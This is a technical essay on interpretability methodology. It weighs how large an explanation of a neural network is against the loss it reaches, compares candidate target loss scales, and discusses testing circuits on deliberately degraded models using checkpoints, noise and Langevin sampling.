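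The decomposition does less well in the worst-case test, in which an optimiser searches for the most harmful strengths for the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps, the divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats. After 160 steps it was 25 nats, compared with 67 for a model with all its weight matrices set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is not robust to that much optimisation, but argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable.

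A harder test can also make the explanation much larger. On "The prince lost his crown", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. When the team searched for the fewest subcomponents that predict "his" with all others off, six were enough. When the prediction also had to withstand harmful settings of the other subcomponents, the search kept 160. With only those 160 on, the probability of "his" rose to 1.000 and the loss fell to almost zero, compared with 0.67 nats for the full model, because the explanation omits the computations that favour other words. Six subcomponents were also enough to predict "her" in a similar sentence about a princess, but the team notes that those six fail to suppress other pathways in the model that would predict different words.

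### What counts as size

The 26 heads in the indirect object circuit make up 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues also restrict each head to particular token positions, so the circuit makes up only 1.1% of all pairs of heads and positions. Neither figure includes the multilayer perceptrons, the network's other main type of layer. Wang and colleagues left those layers running throughout, and found that the model couldn't do the task when they removed all of them except the first.

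Counting edges makes such omissions harder, but it treats all edges as equally easy to understand. The count is most useful when a reader can understand each edge on its own. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. Ten edges in a dense model may therefore take more work to explain than ten in a sparse one.

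Different methods also use units of different sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their subcomponents with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer using only a few active features at a time. In their model, an ordinary transcoder feature consists of 1,536 numbers, while a subcomponent of a perceptron matrix consists of 3,840. Each perceptron has two such matrices. Some transcoder features write to several layers, which makes them larger than ordinary ones. They therefore compare the methods using three measures of size: active units per module, active units per reconstructed layer, and total active parameters.

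All three definitions count what is active on a given input, and that count can be small even if the complete explanation is huge. Writing out all 10,000 or so live subcomponents would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger matrices. The matrices they explain contain about 28 million. The decomposition therefore gives a short account of each prediction, but its account of the whole network may not be shorter than the matrices themselves. An autoencoder with 16 million features has the same problem.

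Description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, puts all these explanations on one scale. It includes information that a count of parts leaves out. For example, if one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits, in addition to the bits for its value. But description length depends on what the reader already has. A full table of token pairs for GPT-2's vocabulary has 2.5 billion entries, about twenty times as many as GPT-2 small has weights, but a reader who has the corpus can rebuild the table from the instruction "count the pairs in this corpus". Another approach measures size by the length of a proof about the network's behaviour, which also includes the reasoning that connects the explanation to the loss.

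### When two curves cross

If one method's explanations have a lower loss than another's at every size, that method is better whatever the target. Often neither method has the lower loss at every size. In the following invented example, the model's loss is 3.50 nats. The first method builds explanations from attention heads, and the second builds them from finer features.

| Connections in the explanation | Loss with heads | Loss with features |
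|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.40 | 5.20 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| 100,000 | 3.80 | 3.55 |

To reach a loss of 4.0 nats, the method based on heads needs 1,000 connections. The method based on features needs about 3,200, if its loss falls steadily with each tenfold increase in size. To reach 3.7, features need 10,000 connections, while heads fall short even with 100,000. The curves cross at a loss of about 3.9, so heads give the smaller explanation only for targets above that.

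Features would get the better area score over the same range, because sizes above 10,000 account for 90% of the horizontal axis. But they would be the wrong choice for someone who wants the shortest explanation that reaches a loss of 4.0.

In Goodfire's comparison, subcomponents gave a lower loss than transcoders for a given size, under all three definitions, when each method was trained in its usual way. But transcoders are at a disadvantage when the test measures loss, because they are usually trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while Goodfire's method trains on the model's final output. When the team also trained the methods on matching objectives, subcomponents no longer had the lower loss at every size, although they held up better when the training and testing objectives differed.

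Researchers sometimes look for a stopping point where the curve bends and adding more parts brings little improvement. The position of the bend depends on the scale of the size axis. The curve for heads bends at around 1,000 connections when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, nearly the whole drop appears at the left edge, and the curve looks flat from about 10,000 connections.

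## Which loss level an interpretation should reach

A size-loss curve gives the smallest explanation for each target loss, but it can't show which target to use. In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob considers several candidates, starting with the strictest, and then proposes his own scale.

### The model's own loss

The strictest target is to match the model's own loss exactly. Vaintrob objects that every network contains noise. Some of it comes from the data, since a photograph of a cat also records dirt on its fur and flaws in the camera. Some comes from the finite training set, since a different sample of cat pictures would have produced a slightly different network. Training adds more noise through the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the coarse steps by which it adjusts the weights.

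The fourth source is approximation. Many networks are built from units that can only produce functions made of straight pieces. If such a network approximates x² between 0 and 1 with ten equal pieces that join at points on the curve, its largest error is 0.0025. With a hundred pieces, the largest error is 0.000025, and no amount of data or training removes it. "This part squares its input" is still a good interpretation, and Vaintrob would be suspicious of any interpretation that didn't allow for such errors.

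An explanation can sometimes match the model's loss without reproducing its noise. Approximation errors and training accidents often raise cross-entropy loss, so an explanation that replaces them with the exact function may predict as well as the model or better. Noise that lowers the loss is a harder problem. Under KL divergence, errors that raise the loss are an obstacle too, because KL penalises every departure from the model.

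Vaintrob also accepts that narrow experiments can be done at the model's own loss. The indirect object study, for example, concerns one behaviour on one type of sentence, and its researchers don't have to explain everything else the network does.

### Memorised training examples

A more selective rule would require an explanation to cover every behaviour that lowers the training loss and no others. This rule excludes useless noise but includes memorised examples.

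Vaintrob cites evidence that networks use only a fraction of their parameters for general rules, and that each spare direction in the weights can store roughly one training example. If a network with 100,000 weights learns to recognise handwritten digits from the 60,000 training images of MNIST and needs a tenth of its weights for general rules, the other 90,000 could store the whole training set. Vaintrob adds that real networks may not memorise this much, because developers often stop training too early.

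If the network memorises one of its 60,000 training images, and that image previously had a loss of 3 nats, the average training loss falls by 3/60,000, or 0.00005 nats. Memorising a thousand such images lowers it by 0.05 nats. To recover that 0.05 nats, an explanation would have to describe a thousand separate memories, including where the network stores each one and why it doesn't interfere with the general rules.

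An interpretation can safely leave out memorisation only in some networks. *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, by Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, contrasts a model that learns the true function and memorises the leftover noise with one that relies on memorisation instead of learning the function. An account of the general rules describes the first model well, but it misses most of how the second reaches its low training loss. Memorised examples can also help on new data. The blog post *Memorization vs Generalization* (2024) explains a theoretical result that, when many kinds of example are rare in the data, a learning algorithm has a higher error than necessary if it fails to fit the examples it saw only once.

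An explanation could state that the network memorises examples, roughly how much it memorises, and how much this reduces the loss, without listing the examples.

### Rare passages and irregular verbs

Measuring on test data excludes behaviours that help only in training. Under the corresponding rule, an interpretation must explain every behaviour that lowers the test loss, and Vaintrob thinks this is still too strict. His example is a quotation from obscure fan fiction that a few dozen enthusiasts have posted online. Copies end up in both the training and the test data, so a circuit that stores the quotation lowers the test loss. But it is far less general than a circuit for facts about Paris or for the way programmers write comments in Python.

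In a follow-up essay, *The generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob gives a more ordinary case. A student of French learns one rule for a whole class of regular verbs but has to memorise each irregular one. Any large French corpus has about the same share of irregular verbs in its training and test parts, so comparing the two losses can't show which knowledge is more general. Vaintrob suggests comparing efficiency instead, meaning how much a circuit improves performance relative to its complexity. A programmer in 1985 with very little memory would keep the regular rule and drop the exceptions.

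The essay illustrates this with an artificial task in which a program must decide whether a ten-letter string begins with one of a list of special prefixes. The table shows part of the list for an alphabet of 100 letters, with figures rounded.

| Length of prefix | Number of special prefixes | Accuracy gained from all of them | Share of strings each one covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
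| 3 letters | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 4 letters | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000,000 |

Every prefix, up to the full ten letters, improves accuracy on new strings, so the test-loss rule requires all of them. Anyone willing to give up one percentage point of accuracy could drop the million four-letter prefixes.

Researchers can't usually measure the generality or efficiency of every circuit in a real network. Vaintrob therefore uses test loss as a practical substitute, allowing some gap between the explanation's loss and the model's. If an explanation is as short as it can be for its loss, widening the gap should remove the least efficient circuits first. Researchers still need a way to choose the size of the gap.

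### The Watanabe scale

One possible source is singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, studies the free energy of a model, a score that combines how badly it fits the data with how complex it is. For n training examples, the free energy is approximately

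F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss at the best parameter setting and λ measures complexity. In simple statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, and in neural networks it can be much smaller.

Suppose a network could add a circuit that lowers its loss by ΔL and raises its complexity by Δλ. The addition lowers the free energy only if nΔL is greater than Δλ ln n, which means

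ΔL/Δλ > (ln n)/n.

The right-hand side is a minimum efficiency that depends only on the number of training examples. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, it is 11.0/60,000, or about 0.00018 nats per unit of complexity. Vaintrob calls this the Watanabe scale. The same quantity appears in Watanabe's method for estimating the free energy. The method averages the loss over randomly drawn parameter settings, and a rise in loss of (ln n)/n makes a setting less probable by a factor of e.

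Memorising one of n training examples improves accuracy by 1/n and, on Vaintrob's account, the loss by an amount of order (ln n)/n. Circuits below the Watanabe scale are therefore no more efficient than storing examples one by one. If the program in the prefix task learned from a million strings, memorising one string would improve the loss about as much as learning a three-letter prefix, and learning a four-letter prefix would improve it less than either.

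Replying to Heimersheim's questions about the essay, Vaintrob wrote that this is the wrong scale to use in general, because it does not depend on the network or the behaviour under study. With ten times as many digit images, the scale would shrink from 0.00018 to 0.000022 nats, but he doubts that the network would behave very differently. The scale is also designed for only one of the four sources of noise, the finite sample. He thinks the others may matter more in models with far fewer parameters than data, such as BERT, an early language model with about 100 million parameters trained on about 3 billion words.

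If each word counts as one example, the Watanabe scale for BERT is about 0.000000007 nats, while current explanations of language models miss the model's loss by tenths of a nat. Vaintrob likewise says that most interpretability experiments are much too rough for memorised examples to be an issue.

The formula also becomes exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with finite data its errors in large networks could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) prove, under certain assumptions, that estimates of λ for language models hardly respond to weak patterns in the data, so the estimates describe a simplified version of the text. They also note that researchers often depart from Watanabe's setting because the random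 drawing works better at other settings.

The Watanabe scale is therefore most useful as a lower limit. Demanding more precision than this means asking for an explanation of individual memories, but the scale doesn't show how much less precision is acceptable.

### The natural scale

Vaintrob's own proposal in *Dmitry's Koan* is that the natural scale is L₁ − L∞, where L₁ is the model's loss and L∞ is the loss a perfect predictor would have. Nobody knows L∞ for text, so he substitutes the loss of a much better model. For Claude 2, the scale would be roughly Claude 2's loss minus Claude 5's.

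He proposes to call a behaviour general if it survives when the researcher degrades the model by about this amount. The degraded model then has a loss of

L₁ + (L₁ − L∞) = 2L₁ − L∞.

Heimersheim asked what this would mean with actual numbers. If Claude 5 had a loss of 0.5 and Claude 2 a loss of 3.5, the gap would be 3, and an explanation of Claude 2 would only need to reach a loss of 6.5. This requirement is very weak, because Thomas's token-pair model already reached 5.73. Even an explanation cruder than token-pair counts would be good enough on the natural scale.

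Converting loss to compute shows that the target is lenient even with realistic losses, not just with Heimersheim's invented ones, where the gap of 3 nats is unusually large. If L∞ is the floor of the scaling law, the target is always twice as far above the floor as the model is. For a model with a loss of 2.0 and the Hoffmann floor of 1.69, the target would be 2.31. The explanation's compute equivalent is then (1/2)^(1/γ) for every model on the curve, which is about 1% with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 2% with Besiroglu and colleagues'. Using a real model in place of the perfect predictor makes the gap smaller and the target stricter, by an amount that depends on which better model exists.

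Vaintrob replied that natural scales are much too fine for most present experiments. He would degrade the model as far as possible without losing the effect under study, to isolate that effect from memorised details and other distractions. He compares this to heating hydrogen gas until its molecules break up into atoms.

For a narrow experiment this is a reasonable answer. A researcher who wants to isolate one mechanism isn't trying to explain the model's overall loss, so a very high loss is fine as long as the mechanism still works. But the scale can't be too coarse, because *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that random sampling with too much freedom may move away from the trained network to a different solution.

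But the reply doesn't meet Heimersheim's objection for explanations of whole models. He was asking how much of Claude 2 an explanation should cover, and a rougher scale lowers that requirement further. The published results also don't suggest that the natural scale is too fine for such explanations. The compute equivalents of OpenAI's autoencoder (10%) and Goodfire's decomposition (8% to 27%) are well above the 1% or 2% that the natural scale requires, although neither comes close to a full account of its model. Vaintrob is tentative about the proposal, and writes that it isn't obvious that this scale is a good way to separate general behaviours from memorised ones.

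### When several circuits do the same job

An interpretation can also miss a whole mechanism even if the gap in nats is small. In another of Vaintrob's examples, this happens when a network answers a question in several ways at once.

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions with three circuits, each using different evidence. One might recognise an animal by its nose and another by its ears. Each circuit alone gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply. The network can do this by adding logits, with each circuit contributing ln 100, or about 4.6, to the logit difference.

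For odds of r to 1 on the right answer, the loss is ln(1 + 1/r), or about 1/r when r is large. The last column of the table uses an even guess as the baseline.

| Circuits in the explanation | Odds on the right answer | Loss (nats) | Fraction of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 to 1 | 0.00995 | 98.6% |
| Two | 10,000 to 1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| Three (the full model) | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.000001 | 100% |

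An explanation that misses one of the three circuits looks almost perfect because it recovers 99.99% of the loss, but its loss is 100 times the model's, which is a large gap on a logarithmic scale. An explanation that misses two circuits still recovers 98.6%.

These losses apply to inputs on which all the circuits favour the right answer. If each circuit is independently wrong on one input in 101, as odds of 100 to 1 imply, the circuits will sometimes disagree, and those inputs account for most of the average loss. The average loss is then about 0.0146 with two circuits and 0.0016 with three. The two-circuit loss is about nine times the three-circuit loss, instead of 100 times, and the two-circuit explanation still recovers 98% of the loss.

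For tasks that a model performs almost perfectly, a target stated as a ratio is therefore more informative than a percentage. Requiring the explanation's loss to be at most twice the model's would reject the two-circuit explanation in both calculations. On ordinary text, the compute equivalent already serves this purpose, because it depends on the ratio of the two losses after the floor is subtracted from each.

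### What can be left out as noise

The choice of target would matter less if a network's circuits fell into clearly separate groups, because any cutoff between the groups would select the same circuits. Networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, seem to work this way. If the clock has p hours, there are p² possible sums, and a general circuit helps with all of them while a memorised sum helps with only one. In *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob reports that his measurements with Nina Panickssery closely fit a picture of two groups, with the general circuits more efficient despite being more complex. *Memorization-generalization in practice* recommends trying a range of scales and looking for gaps between groups, whereas singular learning theory usually uses a single scale just above memorisation.

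Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did not find such a gap in a small language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as 331 million "virtual weights". Each virtual weight gives the direct influence of one interpretable unit on another, such as that of the current token on the score of a possible next token. Most of these influences must pass through a channel of only 256 numbers, so they interfere with one another, and some large weights are only side effects of this interference.

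One such weight connects the token "IN" to "utions". It is the largest weight from "IN" to any next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. A researcher who looked for large weights to interpret the network would mistake it for something the model had learned.

The team scored each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. A weight with a strong effect on the outputs can be harmful, meaning that removing it lowers the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, because other parts of the network almost always outweigh it.

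The team then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Almost half the virtual weights make practically no difference, so an explanation can leave them out under any target discussed here except an exact match or something near the Watanabe scale. As it leaves out more weights, the loss rises gradually. Turner and colleagues found that effective and ineffective weights lie on a continuum covering about ten orders of magnitude, with no clean split between them. Permitted gaps of 0.01 and 0.07 nats lead to explanations of very different sizes, and neither gap corresponds to a point in the distribution where noise ends.

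Sorting the weights by helpfulness doesn't produce a boundary either. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48% lowered the loss on average. The team measured this on a billion tokens, about ten times the amount of text the model was trained on, so memorised passages can't account for much of the result. The strongest weights were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed among those of moderate effectiveness.

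These results come from a single tiny model. The rewriting also depends on a transcoder, and the team added a correction for the transcoder's errors. This correction lowers the losses in the table, but the scores don't cover it. The team suspects that other units would give a sparser description of the same network, in which case more of the network could be removed for the same increase in loss.

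With the present units, a slightly stricter target makes the explanation much larger. The team estimates that 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness. Covering 99% takes 13.6%, or about 45 million, which is over fifteen times as many numbers as the original network contains. Both estimates assume that the weights act separately, so removing many at once could increase the loss more than estimated.

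## Testing a circuit on deliberately degraded models

A researcher can degrade a model until it has a chosen loss, then test an explanation on the degraded model, instead of choosing a loss for the explanation to reach. Vaintrob recommends this for circuits. If a circuit still works in a much worse copy of the network, it probably doesn't depend on the details that the copy has lost.

### Vaintrob's recipe

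The method in *Dmitry’s Koan* needs a family of models ordered by a measure of complexity, c, such as the share of training completed. At c = 0 the model has random weights, and its loss is the baseline. At c = 1 it is the model under study. Values above 1 represent better models, which do not need to be built. The models between 0 and 1 are the degraded versions, and neighbouring ones should have similar weights and circuits.

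To test a circuit at a loss L, somewhere between the baseline and the model's own loss, the researcher takes three steps:

1. Measure the loss of the degraded models at various values of c.
2. Find the value of c at which the loss is about L.
3. Run the experiment on that model.

The experiment can test a prediction about the model or measure a property of it, such as the fraction of loss a circuit recovers.

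At one point the essay calls for degraded models with "lower loss" than the original. This must be a slip, because the rest of the procedure works only if the degraded models have higher loss.

### Why a real effect should survive

Vaintrob explains his reason more clearly in a later note, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*. Intervening on a network to find or produce a behaviour always makes the network worse. The intervention may have isolated a real circuit and caused some incidental damage, or it may have combined parts of several other circuits into something that only looks like a circuit because of how the researcher set up the experiment. It is hard to tell which happened because a network has so many parameters, and most of them serve several purposes.

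Suppose a model has a loss of 3.50 nats on ordinary text. An intervention makes it write the wrong name on 90% of prompts, but also raises its loss to 3.80. A researcher then degrades the original model until its loss is 4.20 and repeats the intervention. The model still writes the wrong name on 85% of prompts, and its loss rises only to 4.21. By Vaintrob's argument, this should make us considerably more confident that the circuit is real, because the degradation has removed most of what the intervention used to disturb, leaving fewer pieces that could combine into an artefact.

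The intervention must stop doing harm while the effect persists. The first condition isn't enough alone, since enough degradation will always remove the harm, because an intervention can't do much harm to a network with random weights. In reply to a comment, Vaintrob adds that the researcher must not design the degradation with the experiment in mind, since it would be easy to choose noise that spares the circuit.

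Vaintrob suggests trying this on a study called "Look Before you Leap", which uses activation patching, the copying of activations from one prompt into another. By his account, patches in late layers make the model answer the second prompt with information from the first, while the model corrects patches in early layers. This suggests that early layers gather all the context and late layers only process it further. But patching also harms the model, so the word "all" is hard to defend. Vaintrob would repeat the experiment at several levels of degradation and look for one where patching the late layers no longer raises the loss. He says this would be definitive evidence for the claim at that level of precision. That seems too strong, because a badly degraded model might have stopped using context altogether, which would also make the patch harmless. The researcher would also have to show that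 information from the first prompt still reaches the answer.

### Earlier checkpoints and plain noise

Checkpoints saved during the model's training are the most convenient degraded models, if the developer has published them. An early checkpoint lacks whatever is hard for the network to learn. Vaintrob doubts that this is the right thing to remove when separating general behaviours from memorised ones, because networks often learn less general behaviours first and generalise later.

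The order may differ between networks. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) examined which photographs an image classifier treats alike at different stages of training. Early checkpoints separated broad kinds, such as animals from objects, and later ones formed narrower groups, such as dogs. An early checkpoint of that network does seem to have the broad distinctions but lack the fine ones.

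Another option is to add random noise to the weights or activations until the loss reaches the target. A commenter on the essay pointed out an even simpler method, moving the weights in a straight line until the loss is high enough. Both take little compute, but neither accounts for which parts of the network matter most, so they may damage a general circuit as much as a memorised sentence.

The commenter who compared possible complexity measures noted that they imply different ideas of generality. A model with limited capacity should learn the most important parts of the data and miss rare ones, while a model with limited data should learn a coarse version of everything and miss fine details and exceptions. A circuit could therefore work under one kind of degradation and fail under another without being an artefact.

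### Sampling weights near the trained ones

Vaintrob's preferred method draws new weights at random from the neighbourhood of the trained ones, favouring those with a low loss. It comes from singular learning theory, where researchers use it to measure the complexity of a trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the probability of drawing weights w as

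p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

Here w\* is the trained network's weights, L is the average loss on n training examples, γ sets how strongly the distribution holds w near w\*, and β is the inverse temperature. A large β allows only weights with nearly the original loss, and lowering β, which raises the temperature, also allows weights with higher loss.

To draw from this distribution, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the trained weights, each step changes them by

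Δw = (ε/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w\* − w)] + noise,

where ε is the step size and also the variance of the noise. The first term lowers the loss as in ordinary training, the second pulls the weights back towards the original ones, and the noise pushes them around. After enough steps, the three roughly balance, and the current weights are a sample.

Lau and colleagues use the samples to estimate the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly a given loss constrains the weights. If V(r) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within r of the trained network's, then V(r) is roughly proportional to r^λ when r is small. Halving the permitted rise in loss shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights that qualify. The estimate is

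λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network).

Rearranged, this gives the rise in loss to expect at a given temperature:

excess loss ≈ λ/(nβ).

A simple case shows where the relation comes from. Suppose that changing one weight by x raises the loss by hx²/2, and that γ is small enough to ignore. The samples then follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ). h cancels because the variance is inversely proportional to it. With d such weights, the total is d/(2nβ), which matches the relation with λ = d/2. If the loss rises as x⁴ instead, the weight contributes 1/4 to λ, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing.

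### Choosing the temperature for a target loss

For a target loss L_t and a model loss L_m, the relation gives

nβ = λ/(L_t − L_m).

If λ is 50, nβ should be 500 for a target loss 0.1 nats above the model's, and 100 for a target 0.5 nats above. These values are starting points, because the estimate of λ can change with the temperature. The researcher has to draw samples at the chosen setting, measure their loss and adjust nβ.

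*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) treats nβ as the effective size of the dataset. If we replace n with nβ in the calculation behind the Watanabe scale, a circuit should survive only when it lowers the loss by more than about (ln nβ)/(nβ) nats per unit of complexity. This threshold is 0.012 when nβ is 500 and 0.046 when nβ is 100, so raising the temperature removes the less efficient circuits first. The formula is only a rough guide at such small values of nβ.

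Researchers already sample at temperatures far above Watanabe's. For Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet report an nβ of 10, whereas Watanabe's setting, n/ln n, would be about 11 billion if each of the 300 billion training tokens counted as one example. They use higher temperatures mostly for practical reasons. A larger nβ requires smaller steps, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* explains that the gradient then outweighs the noise, so the sampler needs larger batches and longer runs. But Chen and Murfet also describe the temperature as a "resolution dial". For example, as β rises, the estimate of λ begins to include rarer token pairs.

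Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step, and Vaintrob puts the total between fine-tuning and retraining. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) ran eight sequences of 4,000 steps with an nβ of 30, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each. This took about an hour on one of Google's AI chips for each training run studied.

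### Does sampling keep the general circuits?

Langevin sampling should preserve the important parts of a model better than plain noise does. Suppose a model has only two weights. Changing the first by x raises the loss by 50x², and changing the second by y raises it by y²/2. Equal noise in both weights raises the loss by 0.01 nats when its standard deviation is 0.014, and 99% of the increase comes from the first weight. Langevin sampling raises the loss by the same amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second, and each weight contributes half of the increase.

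The weights that store a memorised example have little effect on the average loss. In this they resemble the second weight, which Langevin sampling disturbs seven times as much as plain noise does. For this reason, Vaintrob describes the sampled network as a maximally general algorithm that still has the chosen loss.

The pull towards the trained weights weakens this advantage. With a pull of strength γ, the variance in a direction of steepness h is 1/(nβh + γ). If γ is much larger than nβh, the variance is about 1/γ whatever the steepness, and Langevin sampling amounts to plain noise. Chen and Murfet's settings for Pythia-6.9B include a γ of 300, so under this approximation the pull dominates in every direction with h well below 30. These are the flat directions where Langevin sampling is supposed to differ most from plain noise.

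A weaker pull lets the weights drift further. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports that Langevin sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size, even with standard settings, so the paper had to explicitly confine its samples to a small neighbourhood. At the temperatures where its estimates passed their checks, the confined samples were distributed almost as if the loss had no effect. A low temperature reduces this drift, but *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that the sampler then explores less, which makes estimates noisier.

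"Maximally general" also doesn't identify a single network. One commenter observed that one network might keep a few very general circuits and some memorised ones, while another with the same loss keeps many circuits of moderate generality. Another commenter pointed out that a network could have two fragile circuits, and that most samples at a given loss might damage one or the other but not both. Vaintrob suggests running the experiment on a single sample, but several would be safer because a circuit might survive in one by chance.

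### The explained-loss curve

A researcher can test one explanation on a series of models and plot an explained-loss curve, the fraction of loss that the explanation recovers in each model, from the weakest to the strongest. The researcher has to measure both the model's loss and the explanation's loss again for each model, but the baseline stays the same.

Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers, so giving each a probability of one half yields a baseline loss of 0.693 nats. The full model has a loss of 0.05, and two degraded versions have losses of 0.20 and 0.40. The table shows two invented circuits that differ only in how they perform in the weakest model.

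| | Weak model | Middle model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's loss | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| First circuit's loss | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Recovered by first circuit | 97% | 92% | 77% |
| Second circuit's loss | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Recovered by second circuit | 32% | 92% | 77% |

The first circuit predicts better in each stronger model, but it recovers a smaller share of the loss because the model improves faster than the circuit. The circuit explains nearly all of the weak model but only part of the full one, which is the outcome Vaintrob hopes for when a model is degraded.

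The second circuit's curve peaks in the middle. The weak model still predicts much better than an even guess, but most of that improvement comes from something other than this circuit. A researcher who tested only the full model couldn't distinguish the two circuits, and one who tested only the weak model would reject the second, even though it recovers 92% in the middle model.

The curve gets less reliable for the weakest models. A model with a loss of 0.68 is only 0.013 nats better than the baseline, so an error of 0.005 nats in the circuit's loss shifts the percentage by 38 points.

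### Abilities that appear only at scale

A commenter on *Dmitry's Koan* used curves like these to question the whole approach. He understood Vaintrob to expect that circuits improve gradually as complexity increases, without a sudden change in kind. If so, a good circuit should recover close to 100% of the loss in weak models and a falling share in stronger ones, as the first circuit does.

But some algorithms may be simple to describe and still need a large network to run. The commenter suggested that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, might appear only in language models above a certain size. A circuit for such an ability would recover little in small models, recover the most near the size at which the ability becomes dominant, and then recover less as the model adds other abilities. Loss would then be a less natural scale for judging how well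 we understand the circuit, because the circuit would fail in the weaker models, where a general mechanism is supposed to be clearest.

Vaintrob largely agreed. He expects an inefficient circuit to fade exponentially once the temperature exceeds a level characteristic of that circuit, so sampling could switch some behaviours off almost completely. In physics, the temperatures at which different forces matter are many orders of magnitude apart, so physicists can isolate one force. He doubts that neural networks have such wide gaps. A few simple circuits might separate cleanly, but he thinks the commenter's messier picture is more likely for most phenomena.

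He also proposed combining two degradations that work in opposite directions. Early checkpoints or small models tend to lack circuits that are hard to learn, while sampling at a high temperature removes inefficient ones. Together they might isolate behaviours within a limited range.

The objection is strongest when the series consists of separately trained models of different sizes, because a small model may never have learned the circuit. A degraded copy of the large model starts with the circuit. But the curve can still peak in the middle if the circuit is fragile, so failure at one level of degradation isn't good evidence that a circuit is an artefact.

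### Is the degraded model the right one to study?

Another commenter didn't see why the intermediate model was needed. Sampling a more general algorithm makes sense if the aim is to reverse-engineer the degraded model, but researchers want to understand the original model.

Vaintrob answers that the degraded model is used to test a claim about the original. A good degradation should keep a subset of the original's circuits and add few new ones, so a circuit that works in the degraded model probably exists in the original too. The test doesn't show how important the circuit is there. For example, the first circuit in the table recovers 97% of the loss in the degraded model but 77% in the original.

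The answer also depends on the degraded model containing a subset of the original's circuits. Researchers can check this for earlier checkpoints by looking for the same circuit at each stage of training.

### Circuits across training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits through training in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over about 300 billion tokens of training. The team studied four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement. At each checkpoint, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

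The heads in the circuits changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task stayed about the same.

The algorithm was much more stable. For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps in the final Pythia-160M, then measured how much each step depended on the expected type of head at other checkpoints. To do this, they compared the effect of ablating those heads with that of ablating everything that could influence the step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed steady even when individual heads changed roles.

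Whether a circuit still applies at an earlier checkpoint therefore depends on how the researcher describes it. A list of heads from the final model will probably leave out the head that did the copying between 4 and 30 billion tokens. Its explained-loss curve could be low at those checkpoints even though the network was following the same algorithm. An explanation that specifies types of head, and lets the researcher identify them again in each model, would do better but is easier to fit after the fact.

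Early checkpoints also offer few useful levels of loss. The heads that copy names appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, and circuits from before the model can do the task are generally not meaningful. Pythia's regular checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only three fall within the period when the circuit is forming.

The study doesn't provide explained-loss curves, because Tigges and colleagues searched for a new circuit at each checkpoint and fixed the required performance rather than the circuit. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and all the models came from one family. The researchers think that harder tasks, which more algorithms could solve, may well behave differently.

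### Experiments with sampled weights

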